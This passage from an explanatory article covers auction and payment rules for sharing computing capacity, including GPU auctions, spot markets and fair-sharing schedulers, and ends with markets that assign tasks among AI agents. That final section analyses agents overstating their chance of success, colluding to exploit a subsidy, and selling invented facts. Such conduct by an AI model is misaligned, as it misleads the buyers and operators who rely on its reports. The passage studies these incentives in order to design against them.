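| Value per GPU | Critical price | B | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Value ÷ √GPUs | Critical price | A | 8.49 | 1.51 | 10 |

With k different machines for sale, ranking by value per machine guarantees only 1/k of the best possible welfare, while the square-root ranking guarantees 1/√k. For 64 machines, that is an eighth instead of a sixty-fourth. No fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√k unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. These guarantees are for the worst case, and Lehmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the square-root ranking did far better on average, though only for one distribution of bids.

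Critical prices can bring in less money than VCG even when both rules choose the same winners. Suppose one job bids 20 for one GPU, a second bids 15 for another, and a third bids 20 for the pair. The two single-GPU jobs win. VCG charges the first job 5 and the second nothing. Under the greedy rule, either winner's bid is enough to block the third job, so the other winner could have bid any amount and still won. Both critical prices are therefore zero.

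### Bidders with several uses for the machines

The greedy auction is truthful for a training run that needs exactly eight GPUs and has no use for seven. Many customers are more flexible. Suppose a lab values either of two GPUs at 10 and the pair at 30, and a start-up bids 12 for the first GPU. If the lab is honest, it offers 15 per GPU for the pair, wins both, pays the start-up's 12 for each and gains 30 − 24 = 6. If it reports only 23 for the pair, its offer drops to 11.50 per GPU. The start-up then wins the first GPU, and the lab gets the second for nothing and gains 10. (This is an example from Lehmann and colleagues, with GPUs in place of abstract goods.)

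They also prove that no other payment rule solves the problem if the scheduler ranks bids by value per machine. Suppose the start-up bids 10 for the first GPU, and the lab wants either the second GPU or the pair and bids less than 10 for the second GPU alone. The greedy rule gives the lab the pair if it bids more than 20 for it, and otherwise only the second GPU. A truthful rule has to charge a fixed price for each of these two results, because otherwise the lab would change its bids to get a lower price.

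One possible lab values the pair at just over 20 and the second GPU alone at just under 10. The rule gives it the pair, so it will bid honestly only if the pair costs at most about 10 more than the second GPU alone. Another possible lab values the pair at just under 20 and the second GPU alone at nothing. The rule gives it only the second GPU, so it will bid honestly only if the pair costs at least about 20 more. No prices for the pair and the second GPU meet both conditions.

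Nisan and Ronen prove more broadly that an auction with VCG payments cannot be both truthful and reasonable if its algorithm falls short of the optimum and bidders may have any valuations for bundles. An auction is reasonable if a bidder always gets an item that nobody else wants. A truthful shortcut is to sell the whole cluster as a single lot to the bidder who values it most. This is fast and easy to price, but when two jobs need one GPU each, it turns one away and leaves a GPU idle.

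They propose the second-chance mechanism to get round this. Each bidder reports its valuation and may attach an appeal, an alternative set of bids for the algorithm to try. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on every appeal, then picks the result with the highest total value according to the original reports. In the two-GPU example, B can report its true 6 and ask the mechanism to try a bid of 4 instead. The mechanism finds the allocation worth 10, gives A both GPUs and charges B nothing.

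This is weaker than truthfulness, since a lie that B has not thought of might still benefit B. But whenever B knows of a profitable lie, it can include the lie in its appeal and report its true value. Good appeals take work to find, and the mechanism has to limit how much computing time appeals use.

Exact optimisation is more feasible in practice than the worst-case theory suggests. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) pointed out that commercial solvers had become much better at large problems of this type. An operator that can solve its cases exactly can use ordinary VCG payments. If it has to stop the solver early on a busy day, it gets only an approximate solution, and bidders may again gain by lying.

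### Dividing a cluster by proportion

Some capacity, such as processor time or bandwidth, can be divided into fractions, so allocating it is not a packing problem. Full VCG reports are impractical here because each user would have to state a value for every possible share. In the Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, each user instead names a single amount of money, pays it, and gets a share of the capacity proportional to that payment.

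Suppose lab X values the whole cluster at 4 dollars and lab Y values it at 2, and half the cluster is worth half as much to each. The best outcome gives everything to X. Under the Kelly mechanism, neither lab wants to bid its full value, because each extra dollar buys less additional capacity than the last. In equilibrium X pays 0.89 dollars and Y pays 0.44, so X gets two-thirds of the cluster. This split is worth 3.33 dollars in total, compared with 4 if X got the whole cluster.

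The uniform-price rules of Caragiannis and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, raise each bid to the power 1/α, where α is at most 1, before computing the shares. Setting α = 1 gives the Kelly mechanism. At α = 0.01, small differences between bids lead to very different shares, and in equilibrium X gets 99% of the cluster. Revenue rises from 1.33 dollars to almost exactly 2, which is what VCG would collect. But users still have to guess what others will bid.

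Reducing α to zero would be a mistake because the rule would become a first-price auction that gives the whole cluster to the highest bidder, or splits it equally among tied bidders. If users value their first few machines much more than later ones, the best outcome can be worth n/2 times as much as the equilibrium outcome, where n is the number of users.

### Jobs that arrive over time

A cluster operator has to start work before knowing which jobs will arrive later. A series of auctions can therefore reward lying about arrival times even if each auction is truthful by itself. Suppose an operator sells each hour on one GPU by second-price auction. Job P needs an hour, is worth 8 dollars to its owner, and can run in either of the next two hours. Job Q is worth 6 dollars and can run only in the first hour. Job R is worth 2 dollars and will arrive for the second. If P's owner bids right away,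 P wins the first hour and the owner pays 6 dollars. If the owner pretends that P arrives an hour later, P wins the second hour and the owner pays only 2 dollars.

A truthful price for P is 2, the lowest bid with which it would have run in either hour. The operator can calculate this only after seeing the second hour's bids, so P may run before its price is known. P and R together are worth 10, whereas running Q and then P would have been worth 14. But in the first hour, the operator cannot know whether a more valuable job will arrive in the second and leave P without a machine.

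*Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (Azar, Kalp-Shaltiel and colleagues, 2015) considers jobs of any length that the scheduler can pause and resume. Each user reports a value, a length, an arrival time and a deadline. The paper builds on an earlier theorem that extends monotonicity to all four numbers. A job that gets done must still get done if its owner reports a higher value, a shorter length, an earlier arrival or a later deadline. (The paper prints the last two conditions the wrong way round.) If the scheduler meets these conditions, suitable payments can make it truthful.

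The theorem also assumes that some lies are impossible. Users cannot submit a job before they know about it. They do not understate its length, because an unfinished job is worth nothing to them. They also do not claim a later deadline than the true one, because the operator holds back the results until the reported deadline. A real operator would have to hold back results too, even when a job finished hours before its deadline.

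Even if everyone is honest, no online scheduler can guarantee a fixed share of the value that perfect foresight would achieve if every job has to start immediately to meet its deadline. Azar and colleagues therefore assume some slack. With a slack of 3, a two-hour job has a window of at least six hours. Their scheduler favours jobs with a high value per hour, but it does not start a job too close to its deadline. It interrupts one job for another only if the new one is worth sufficiently more per hour. As slack grows, the guarantee approaches half the value that perfect foresight would achieve.

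This scheduler may still accept a job, run part of it and abandon it. A user with a firm deadline would rather be rejected early enough to go elsewhere. But earlier work proved that a scheduler that has to decide the moment a job arrives cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable value, even with slack. Accepting low-value jobs may block valuable ones that arrive later, but the scheduler can't safely reject them because the valuable ones may never come.

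Azar and colleagues compromise by simulating each job during the first half of its window. If the job finishes in the simulation, the operator promises to run it on a real machine in the second half. This keeps the auction truthful in every respect except that a user may gain by submitting a job late.

The paper constructs a scheduler that is fully truthful and commits in advance, but its guarantees are weak and require long windows. On a single machine, each job's window has to be more than 12 times the job's length, and the guarantee approaches a ninth of the best value as slack grows. On several machines, the window has to be about 140 times the length, so a ten-hour training run would need about 58 days, and the guarantee approaches 1/94. The scheduler may do much better on ordinary workloads, but the proof gives an operator little reason to adopt it.

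### Users who return

Repeated sales create another reason to lie, because a report in one round can affect prices in later rounds. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) examines an operator that allocates one resource in each of many rounds and must stay within long-run limits, such as an energy budget.

Standard software for this problem gives energy a shadow price, an internal charge that rises when the budget is running down too fast and falls when there is energy to spare. It subtracts the charge for the energy each job uses from the job's reported value and picks the job with the highest remainder. Suppose energy has a shadow price of 1 dollar per kilowatt-hour. Job X is worth 9 dollars and uses 4 kilowatt-hours, while job Y is worth 7 dollars and uses 1. Their adjusted values are 5 and 6 dollars,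 so Y wins.

Dai and colleagues charge the winner for its own energy at the shadow price, plus the second-highest adjusted value. Y pays 1 + 5 = 6 dollars, which is its critical price because it would have lost to X with any bid below 6. A user that cares only about the current round therefore does best to report its true value, whatever the others report.

A user that expects to have a valuable job next week may understate its value now, so that the software records little consumption and lowers the shadow price. The payment does not prevent this because it covers only the effect on the current round. Dai and colleagues add two safeguards. The operator keeps the shadow price fixed for a block of rounds, which delays any benefit from manipulation. It also occasionally offers the resource to a random user at a random price, and the user gets it if its reported value is at least that high.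 A user may then pay more than the resource is worth to it if it overstates its value, or miss a chance to buy the resource for less than it is worth if it understates it.

These safeguards work only if users are impatient. Suppose five users share a resource, their values run from 0 to 1, and the operator updates the shadow price every 200 rounds. A user that misstates its value by 0.2 loses only 0.00002 on average from the random offers, because they are rare. If it discounts each later round by a further 10%, the paper's bounds rule out this lie only in about the first 75 of the 200 rounds, when the next update is more than about 125 rounds away. A university group that plans its computing a year ahead may be far more patient.

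An equilibrium provably exists in which users report almost truthfully in most rounds. Over T rounds, its total welfare falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows roughly with √T. This is close to the loss that is unavoidable even when everyone is honest, so getting users to be honest adds little to the operator's loss in the long run. The proof does not rule out other, less honest equilibria. Dai and colleagues also simulated 1,000-round games in which users learned their reporting strategies by trial and error. The simulated users learned to misreport under the standard software and to be nearly truthful under the new rule. Nobody has yet shown that people who run real jobs would respond in the same way.

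### Auctions with real users

*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction in which the price of computer time rose and fell with demand. Users of a PDP-1 computer at Harvard bid for time slots in a play currency called yen, and more important projects received larger allowances. Under monthly budgets, people tended to use the computer unevenly over the month. Sutherland's auction avoided this because users got their yen back once their booked time had passed. Users could openly outbid one another and committed the amounts they bid, so this was not a sealed second-price auction.

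Researchers published several papers on pricing for shared computers in the late 1960s, but interest soon faded. Shneidman and colleagues say this was because the schemes were complex and most machines belonged to a single organisation whose users largely cooperated. Operating-system researchers concentrated instead on keeping processors busy.

Researchers returned to the idea of auctioning computer time when computers joined networks. *Incentive Engineering* (1988) proposed scheduling processor time by auction. Spawn, which Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, implemented a version of this on a network of workstations. Idle machines sold slices of processor time in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and programs bid with funds from their users. A program could pass some of its funds to subprograms, which then bought time on other machines. In experiments, programs obtained processor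 time roughly in proportion to their funding. The second-price rule made each sale simple, but the proof that it is truthful covers only a single auction, and a long computation had to win many slices in a row.

POPCORN extended the idea to computers across the internet. Nisan (1998) reports that the project implemented several kinds of auction, some with bids only from buyers and others with bids from both buyers and sellers, and judged their efficiency by analysis and simulation. The results were favourable. But Shneidman and colleagues, writing about market-based systems in general, observed that earlier projects had seen little real field testing and that researchers had often created the competition for resources artificially.

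From late 2004, researchers used Mirage, an auction at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley, to compete for time on a shared network of sensors. They bid in a virtual currency and could ask for combinations, such as any 16 sensors for four hours before Friday. Winners paid their own bids, which is a first-price rule. Some users soon began to bid very little when they saw that demand was low, while others submitted a series of bids to find the lowest that would win. The designers responded by changing how the auction worked, including what users could see of each other's bids. Much of this is expected under a first-price rule. Mirage is therefore good evidence that researchers will game an allocation system, but it did not test a truthful one.

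In 2009, Murray Stokely and colleagues described auctions inside Google in which engineering teams used internal budgets to trade processors, memory and disk space in different data centres. A clock auction raised the price of whatever was in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. A team could bid for a bundle in one data centre or accept an equivalent bundle elsewhere. The auctions encouraged some teams to move from crowded data centres to emptier ones, which an equal price everywhere would not have done. Because all buyers of a resource in the same place faced the same price, a buyer that wanted several units may have gained by asking for fewer to keep the price down, as Vickrey showed for identical items.

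Amazon's cloud business ran the best-known public example, a spot market that from 2009 sold spare servers at a changing hourly price. Customers stated the most they would pay, paid the current price while it was below that limit, and lost the server when the price rose above it. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues examined the published price histories in 2011 and found long periods in which prices moved seemingly at random within a narrow band. They concluded that an algorithm with a hidden minimum price had probably set most of these prices, although the market looked like an auction in which customers' limits and Amazon's spare capacity set them.

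Even with a hidden minimum price, a customer who cannot influence the price loses nothing by bidding the true maximum it would pay for an hour. But a customer who suspects that Amazon learns from its bids has a reason to bid less. Interruptions also make it harder to judge what an hour is worth, since a job that loses its server after nine hours of a ten-hour run may have to start again.

Amazon ended bidding for spot servers in late November 2017. Spot prices now change gradually with longer-term supply and demand, and customers mostly decide whether to accept a price and the risk of interruption. They can still set a maximum price, but they do not have to. Amazon can reclaim a server when it needs the capacity, even if the customer would pay more.

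### The appeal of a list price

A list price is truthful because nothing a customer says can change it. The customer only has to decide whether the machine is worth the price. But a list price can be inefficient. If a GPU-hour costs $4 and two customers value it at $5 and $9, the one who values it at $5 may buy it first. If the only customer values it at $3, the GPU sits idle. An auction can do better in both cases, but only if customers take part and know what to bid.

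Shneidman and colleagues doubted that users would know how much computing capacity to request. A user often cannot tell how long a program will run or how much memory it will need, since both can depend heavily on the input. Auctions that collect bids for a block of time make this worse, because users have to commit minutes or even days ahead. If users request too little, their jobs may fail. If they request too much without raising their bid, they may lose to a smaller request.

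Bidders also find it hard to put a value on a job. The paper's example is four hours of processor time in the week before a conference deadline. Under a truthful rule, a researcher doesn't need to guess what rivals will bid, but still has to work out what those four hours are worth. Sellers have trouble too, because resources depend on each other. Memory is useless without some processor time, and a program that runs short of memory may slow the disk for everyone else.

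In laboratories that use virtual currency instead of real money, heavy users can run out of credits, new users' credits can devalue existing ones, and credits can run short when people hoard them. Virtual currency also weakens the case for a second-price rule, because the truthfulness proofs assume that a bidder values the money it keeps. Credits that buy only computing have no other use, and if they expire, a user should spend them all, like the value maximisers in the section on autobidding. Its bid then depends on its allowance as well as on the importance of its work, so the committee that sets the allowances has already decided much of who gets capacity.

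Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money. This could also encourage institutions to contribute more machines, since credits in a closed system are worth little to an institution that rarely uses it. They acknowledged that researchers dislike losing computing time to a better-funded group, but said that research grants may already have this effect. An auction that maximises total value, even a truthful one, is of little use to a laboratory that wants to help small projects or newcomers.

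Reservations and quotas avoid many of these difficulties. A company that needs 500 GPUs for three months can sign a contract and plan around it, and a university can give each department a share without asking what its work is worth. Cloud providers sell reservations alongside capacity at hourly list prices and cheaper capacity that they can take back.

Providers of AI models also generally publish prices per token, and several offer a discount on batches of requests that can wait up to a day. Customers can then choose a price according to their urgency, without bidding. A company that needs an answer in a second pays the full price, while one labelling a million old documents can wait and pay less. A customer has no reason to misrepresent its urgency as long as the provider does not change its prices in response to that customer's choices.

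Some GPU businesses still use auctions. Vast.ai, a marketplace for GPUs that belong to many owners, has offered interruptible machines by bidding, with the highest bidder's job running while others wait. This suits jobs that save their progress regularly much better than it suits a company serving live customers.

### Sharing without money

Inside an organisation, the usual alternative to pricing computing capacity is to divide it by a rule. Proportional-share schedulers give each user a weight and divide capacity in proportion to the weights. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* objects that someone has to choose the weights. Users would always ask for the highest weight, and administrators would spend a lot of time choosing weights that would often be wrong, because the value of each task changes.

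In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness (DRF), a rule that requires neither prices nor reports of value. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they need the largest share. DRF divides capacity so that users' shares of their own dominant resources are as equal as possible.

Suppose a cluster has 12 GPUs and 120 processor cores. Each of team X's jobs needs 3 GPUs and 10 cores, so its dominant resource is GPUs. Each of team Y's jobs needs 1 GPU and 30 cores, so its dominant resource is cores. DRF lets each team run three jobs, which gives X 9 of the 12 GPUs and Y 90 of the 120 cores. If the teams had split the cluster in half, each could have run only two.

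X cannot gain by exaggerating. If it claims that each job needs 30 cores, each pair of jobs, one from each team, is counted as needing 60 cores. The cluster then has room for only two pairs, so X gets two jobs instead of three. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that honesty is best in general under their assumptions, including that every user needs resources in fixed proportions and benefits from running more jobs. A user that could replace GPUs with extra cores would not fit this model.

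DRF also doesn't take past use into account. Suppose two teams share 10 GPUs. In the first week, X needs 1 and Y needs 9, so both get what they want. In the second week, both need 9. Equal sharing gives each team 5, although Y has already had nine times as much as X. If X could have stored the output for later, it would have done better to claim its equal share of 5 GPUs in the first week, leaving Y with 5 instead of 9.

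Karma, which Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues presented in 2023, tracks such differences with credits. Teams earn credits when they leave part of their share to others and spend them when they take more than their share. When demand exceeds supply, teams with more credits go first. If the operator guarantees no minimum share, X gets 9 GPUs in the second week and Y gets 1, so each has had 10 in total. The operator can instead guarantee part of each team's share, which protects Y from a sharp drop but evens out past use more slowly.

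A team that overstates its needs under Karma wastes credits on GPUs it cannot use. Understating them can help a team save credits for later, but only if it can predict what everyone will need. If it predicts wrongly, it can lose more than it hoped to gain. This guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness, but it may be enough for colleagues who cannot see each other's plans. Karma credits record only past use, so a team with a deadline tomorrow has no more claim to a GPU than a team with the same balance that could wait a month.

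## Can truthful payments assign tasks among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task such as researching a question or fixing code. If several companies offer agents for the same task, a buyer can hold a procurement auction, give the task to the lowest bidder and pay it the second-lowest bid, so that no bidder gains by misstating its cost. But one agent may fail at a task that another does well, whereas an hour on a given GPU is much the same whoever sells it. The buyer therefore needs to know how likely each agent is to succeed, and often only the agent's owner has a good idea of this.

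### When agents promise too much

Suppose the buyer values success at 20 dollars and failure at nothing. Agent X is more reliable than agent Y but more expensive.

| Agent | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value to the buyer | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 90% | 18 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 60% | 12 | 9 |

X should get the job. A second-price rule pays X 18 − 9 = 9 dollars, which leaves the buyer with Y's net value of 9. X makes a profit of 3 dollars. If agents could lie only about their costs, this rule would be truthful, because 9 dollars is the highest cost X could have stated and still won.

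Now suppose Y claims a 95% chance of success. Its net value appears to be 19 − 3 = 16, so it beats X's 12 and the buyer pays it 19 − 12 = 7 dollars. Y makes a profit of 4. The buyer expects to keep 12 but gets only 5 on average.

Agents can still overstate their chance of success when they are paid only if they succeed. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a buyer that picks the agent with the highest stated chance of success and pays it a fixed amount if it succeeds. If trying costs nothing, every agent will claim to be certain of success, since a higher claim can only help it win.

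### Paying for results

The buyer can solve the problem by making the winner's income depend on the full value of its work. It pays the winner 20 dollars for success and nothing for failure, and in both cases charges the winner the best net value the buyer could have had from another agent.

| Winner | Charge | After success | After failure | Average payment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
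| X, honest | 9 | Receives 11 | Pays 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Y, claiming 95% | 12 | Receives 8 | Pays 12 | 0 | −3 |

X earns as much as before, but Y now loses 3 dollars on average if it wins the job by lying. A winner's expected profit is its true net value minus the best net value that the others report. Its own claims affect whether it wins but not this profit, so it does best to win only when its true net value is the highest. This is the VCG formula with the buyer's value included.

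In work first presented in 2002, Porter and colleagues study payments that depend on whether the agents complete their tasks. For separate tasks whose values add up, they give a mechanism in which honesty about cost and reliability is a dominant strategy. It chooses the agents with the highest expected net value, and neither the buyer nor an honest agent expects a loss.

Truthful payments are harder to design when tasks are valuable only in combination. Suppose a finished report is worth 20 dollars and needs both a researcher and a writer. Each is certain to succeed, costs 3 dollars and has no rival. The report has a net value of 14 dollars, which is lost if either agent drops out. VCG therefore pays each agent its cost plus 14 dollars, or 34 dollars in total for a report worth 20. Porter and colleagues prove that with two or more agents and tasks, no mechanism, VCG or otherwise, can always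 be truthful and efficient while protecting both sides from expected losses.

The writer may also be unable to start until the researcher succeeds. Its expected cost then depends on the researcher's actual reliability, not just on what the researcher reported. The paper's mechanism for such cases makes honesty an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

### What someone has to verify

Both sides have to be able to tell whether the job succeeded. This is fairly easy for code that must pass an agreed set of tests, and much harder for a market study. The buyer should not be the only judge, because in the example it could keep X's work, call it a failure and also collect 9 dollars from X.

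The buyer does not have to check X's costs, but X has a one in ten chance of losing 15 dollars, the 6 it spent and the 9 it owes. Porter and colleagues assume that agents care only about average profit, but a small developer might avoid such a contract because of this risk. It might also be unable to pay after a few failures, so a marketplace would probably have to ask for deposits.

If the buyer can verify costs after the work is done, it can reduce this risk. For example, it could reimburse the winner's actual costs and give both agents, winner and loser, 1% of the net value. When both are honest, X gets the job and each agent expects a bonus of 12 cents. If Y lies and wins, the expected net value falls to 9 dollars and Y's expected bonus to 9 cents. A failure now costs X only 6 cents. Porter and colleagues prove that a mechanism based on compensation and bonuses can leave the buyer with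 almost all of the expected net value while honesty is still an equilibrium. But with bonuses this small, Y gives up only 3 cents by lying.

Either contract also requires agents to know their own abilities. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models poorly predict their chances of success and how many tokens they will use. If Y mistakenly estimated its success rate at 95%, it would bid the same as it does when lying and lose 3 dollars a job. The payments would protect the buyer, but the job would still go to the wrong agent.

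### Matching many requests to many agents

A busy marketplace has to assign many requests at once. In *IEMAS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a system that assigns them using VCG payments and takes advantage of what each agent has stored from earlier requests. When a language model reads a prompt, it can store intermediate results in a KV cache. If the next prompt begins with the same text, as in a continuing conversation, the model can reuse these results and answer faster and more cheaply.

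Suppose agents P and Q each have room for one request, and P has already handled the earlier part of conversation A.

| Request | Value to the client | Cost at P | Cost at Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The best assignment sends A to P and B to Q, for a net value of 8 + 4 = 12, compared with 10 for the reverse. A's client pays P's cost of 2 plus 1, because without A, B could have used P and saved 1. B's client pays only Q's cost of 5, because B displaces nobody.

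Each request needs only one place at one agent, so a fast algorithm can find the best assignment exactly. This lets IEMAS avoid the approximations that make VCG manipulable when jobs need several machines. It collects requests for a few milliseconds and solves the assignment problem for the whole batch. It then solves the problem again for each request, leaving that request out, to calculate the payments. To keep this manageable with thousands of agents, it divides them into groups with separate auctions.

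The paper's abstract claims truthful reporting of capabilities, but its theorem covers only clients' reports of their values and assumes that agents are honest. IEMAS predicts each agent's quality, delay and cost from its past performance instead of asking agents to report their ability. This could work better than asking them, but in the experiments IEMAS learned quality by comparing answers with the benchmark's correct answers, which a marketplace would rarely have.

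IEMAS also reimburses agents for their costs, which would give them a reason to overstate those costs. Liu and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the system can calculate costs from the number of tokens used. Their proof that clients' payments cover agents' costs depends on the same assumption.

Liu and colleagues tested IEMAS by running small open models on graphics cards and sending them questions from three public datasets. They compared it with four routers from the literature and with random assignment. The table shows average cost per request, in the paper's own units, and the delay before the first token of the answer.

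| Dataset | IEMAS cost | Cheapest alternative | IEMAS delay | Fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 6.9 | 9.5 (RouterDC) | 355 ms | 342 ms (GMTRouter) |
| QuAC (long contexts) | 15.9 | 15.4 (MFRouter) | 162 ms | 189 ms (random) |
| HotpotQA (reasoning) | 28.7 | 34.2 (RouterDC) | 284 ms | 372 ms (GMTRouter) |

The paper's headline claim is that IEMAS cuts cost by 35% and latency by up to 2.9 times. The 35% comes from a comparison with MFRouter on CoQA. RouterDC was cheaper than MFRouter on that dataset, and IEMAS cost 27% less than RouterDC. The 2.9 matches the gap between IEMAS and GMTRouter on QuAC, where even random assignment was much faster than GMTRouter. IEMAS also cost slightly more than MFRouter on QuAC.

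IEMAS had a cache hit rate of 80% on CoQA, against 53% for the best alternative. But these gains come from sending requests to agents with the right cache, which an operator could also do with list prices. The evidence on honesty is a simulation of 100 auction rounds in which honest bidders earned more than those that bid too high, too low or at random. The simulation adds little because the proof already covers bids by clients.

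### Services that depend on other services

Agents often need the output of other services, and those services may share a limited input. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) examine which patterns of dependence allow stable prices and truthful reports.

Suppose a city offers traffic alerts, parking forecasts and air-quality reports. An alert needs a camera feed, an air-quality report needs a language model, and a parking forecast needs both. The camera feed and the model can each handle one request. The bids are 8 dollars for an alert, 10 for a parking forecast and 7 for an air-quality report.

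A greedy rule accepts the highest bid first, so it sells the parking forecast, worth 10 dollars, and has nothing left for the other two, which are worth 15 dollars together. The VCG formula then charges the parking buyer 15 dollars for a forecast it values at 10. That buyer would do better to bid 5 and lose, like the job in the previous section that overpaid for a GPU.

The problem is that each input supports both the parking forecast and a service that the other input does not. Lovén and colleagues show that the greedy rule always finds the best allocation if, for any two inputs, the groups of services that rely on them are entirely separate or one group contains the other. Dependencies that branch like a tree meet this condition. If each task also needs only one unit of one service, VCG payments based on the greedy rule are truthful. *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud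 Continuum* (2026) uses the same framework for a market in which a broker matches agents with services.

Stable prices can exist despite an overlap, even when the greedy rule fails. If the camera feed and the model cost 6 dollars each, the parking buyer would have to pay 12 and drops out, while the other two buyers pay 6 each and get what they want. This changes if alerts and air-quality reports also need a third input, weather data. Every service then needs two of the three inputs, so the city can sell only one service. Suppose each service is worth 10 dollars to its buyer and the city sells an alert. The model is idle, so its price should be zero. The camera feed and the weather data must then cost at least 10 each to keep the other two buyers out, but that makes the alert cost at least 20, twice what it is worth, so no prices work.

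VCG would stay truthful under any pattern of dependence if an exact solver found the best allocation, but finding it is NP-hard in general. Lovén and colleagues propose that a company they call an integrator take over the overlapping inputs and sell simpler packages. For example, it might reserve the camera feed for alerts and the model for air-quality reports. This removes the overlap, but then nobody can buy a parking forecast, even if it is worth 20 dollars.

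The paper tests these ideas in simulations with eight services. Under heavy demand, a single overlap made the greedy rule miss the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds. The loss of value was small, since even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95% of the best possible. The effect on honesty was more serious. The paper reports a profitable lie in all ten runs with 90 agents in the version with an overlap, and none in the two versions without one.

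Adding an integrator restored the best allocation of what was still on sale and cut the median delay by 17%. It did so by turning away about 18 of every 92 units of demand. A rule can also create an overlap where there was none. When two services in different parts of the tree had to share a budget, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 14.4% of rounds.

A simpler market, in which prices rise wherever demand exceeds capacity, was not truthful even on the tree. When capacity was tight, agents could gain by misreporting, most often by overstating their values by 10 to 30%. Compared with fixed prices, which do not depend on honest reports, this market did about as well at the highest load and slightly better at medium load.

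The truthfulness result covers what buyers report about their tasks and values. The model assumes integrators are honest, and Lovén and colleagues leave open what happens if one misreports its capacity. They have not deployed the market, but overlaps could easily arise in practice because two workflows only need to share a tool. When the researchers combined two recorded agent workflows through a shared tool, the greedy rule missed the best allocation in 2.6% of rounds.

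### Selling work in progress

A market can let agents buy unfinished work, improve it and sell it on, instead of hiring an agent for each step. The last agent collects the reward for the finished task, and each earlier agent earns what the next one pays. This idea goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s. Chang and colleagues used it in 2020 to train groups of learning agents, with a second-price auction at every step.

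Suppose a correct answer to a question earns 1 dollar. A researcher can gather the facts for 10 cents, and a writer can turn the notes into an answer for 20 cents, so the notes are worth 80 cents to the writer. If nobody else bids, the writer gets the notes for free under the second-price rule. The researcher loses its 10 cents and stops gathering facts.

Chang and colleagues avoided this by giving every agent an exact copy. Two identical writers both bid 80 cents, so the researcher receives the full value of its notes. According to Gemp and colleagues, Chang's group proved that the best overall plan is then an equilibrium, and that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for agents that care only about the current sale. But the winning writer pays 80 cents for notes worth 80 cents to it. Gemp and colleagues object that nobody would run an agent for zero profit, let alone copy it to compete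 with themselves.

When the agents aren't identical, the two highest bids differ, and the rules of a second-price market must specify who gets the difference. Suppose a rival writer has costs of 40 cents and bids 60.

| Rule | Winning writer pays | Researcher receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price with subsidy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second-price without subsidy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
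| First-price | Its own bid | The same bid | 0 |

The subsidy passes the full value back to the researcher, but it is easy to exploit. A writer colluding with the researcher could bid 50 dollars and pay only 60 cents, while the researcher would collect the 50 dollars from the platform. Without the subsidy, the researcher may not earn enough to cover its costs. The first-price rule needs no subsidy, but the writer has to guess how far it can lower its bid.

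None of these rules requires agents to report their ability. A researcher with poor notes gets lower bids for them. This is an advantage over the procurement auction, but only if the next buyer can judge the notes. A researcher that invents convincing facts still gets paid, and the writer bears the loss when the answer is wrong.

Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested all three rules in a simulated translation market. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. With only one agent for each pair of languages, the first-price and unsubsidised second-price markets collapsed, and the subsidised market needed a subsidy of as much as 88 cents for a single sale. With two or more competing agents whose costs differed, the market found the 2-cent route. Two of the four methods for learning first-price bids did badly with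 two competitors, but all of them worked with four.

The researchers required truthful bids in the second-price versions, so these results do not show that agents would choose to bid truthfully. They used only first-price auctions in their later tests with language models. Each agent in those tests consisted of a fixed language model and a small network that learned how much to bid. The baseline was a single agent that planned every step itself, using either the same small model as the bidding agents or a larger one.

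| Measure | Market of small models | Single small model | Single larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News research, success | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| News research, cost per task (cents) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| HotpotQA, success | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| HotpotQA, cost per task (cents) | 0.34 | 0.04 | 1.68 |

In the news test, agents searched four collections of invented documents before another agent wrote the answer. With the best method of learning bids, the market came close to the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the market using the same method cost eight times as much as the single small model and did no better, although each of its agents could see only one paragraph. With PPO, another common method, the market succeeded on only 40% of the news tasks and 58% of the HotpotQA questions, well below the single small model. In a third test, on difficult mathematics,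 an auction decided when to stop improving a solution. It reached 74.8% accuracy, against 72.6% for a language model told to make the same decision.

The prices' contribution is hard to judge because, before agents bid in the news and HotpotQA tests, another language model, the assessor, rated how useful each would be from 0 to 10. The news assessor's instructions were to give the writing agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts had been gathered. Much of the planning may therefore have come from the assessor, which also accounted for most of the market's cost on HotpotQA. A better baseline would skip the auction and let the highest-rated agent act.

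*Markets, not planners*, another 2026 design, returns to procurement and lets contractors hire subcontractors. According to Gemp and colleagues, its agents estimate only their own costs, while one central model estimates the value of the work. The system again assesses agents' ability itself instead of asking them to report it.

### Hidden effort and token bills

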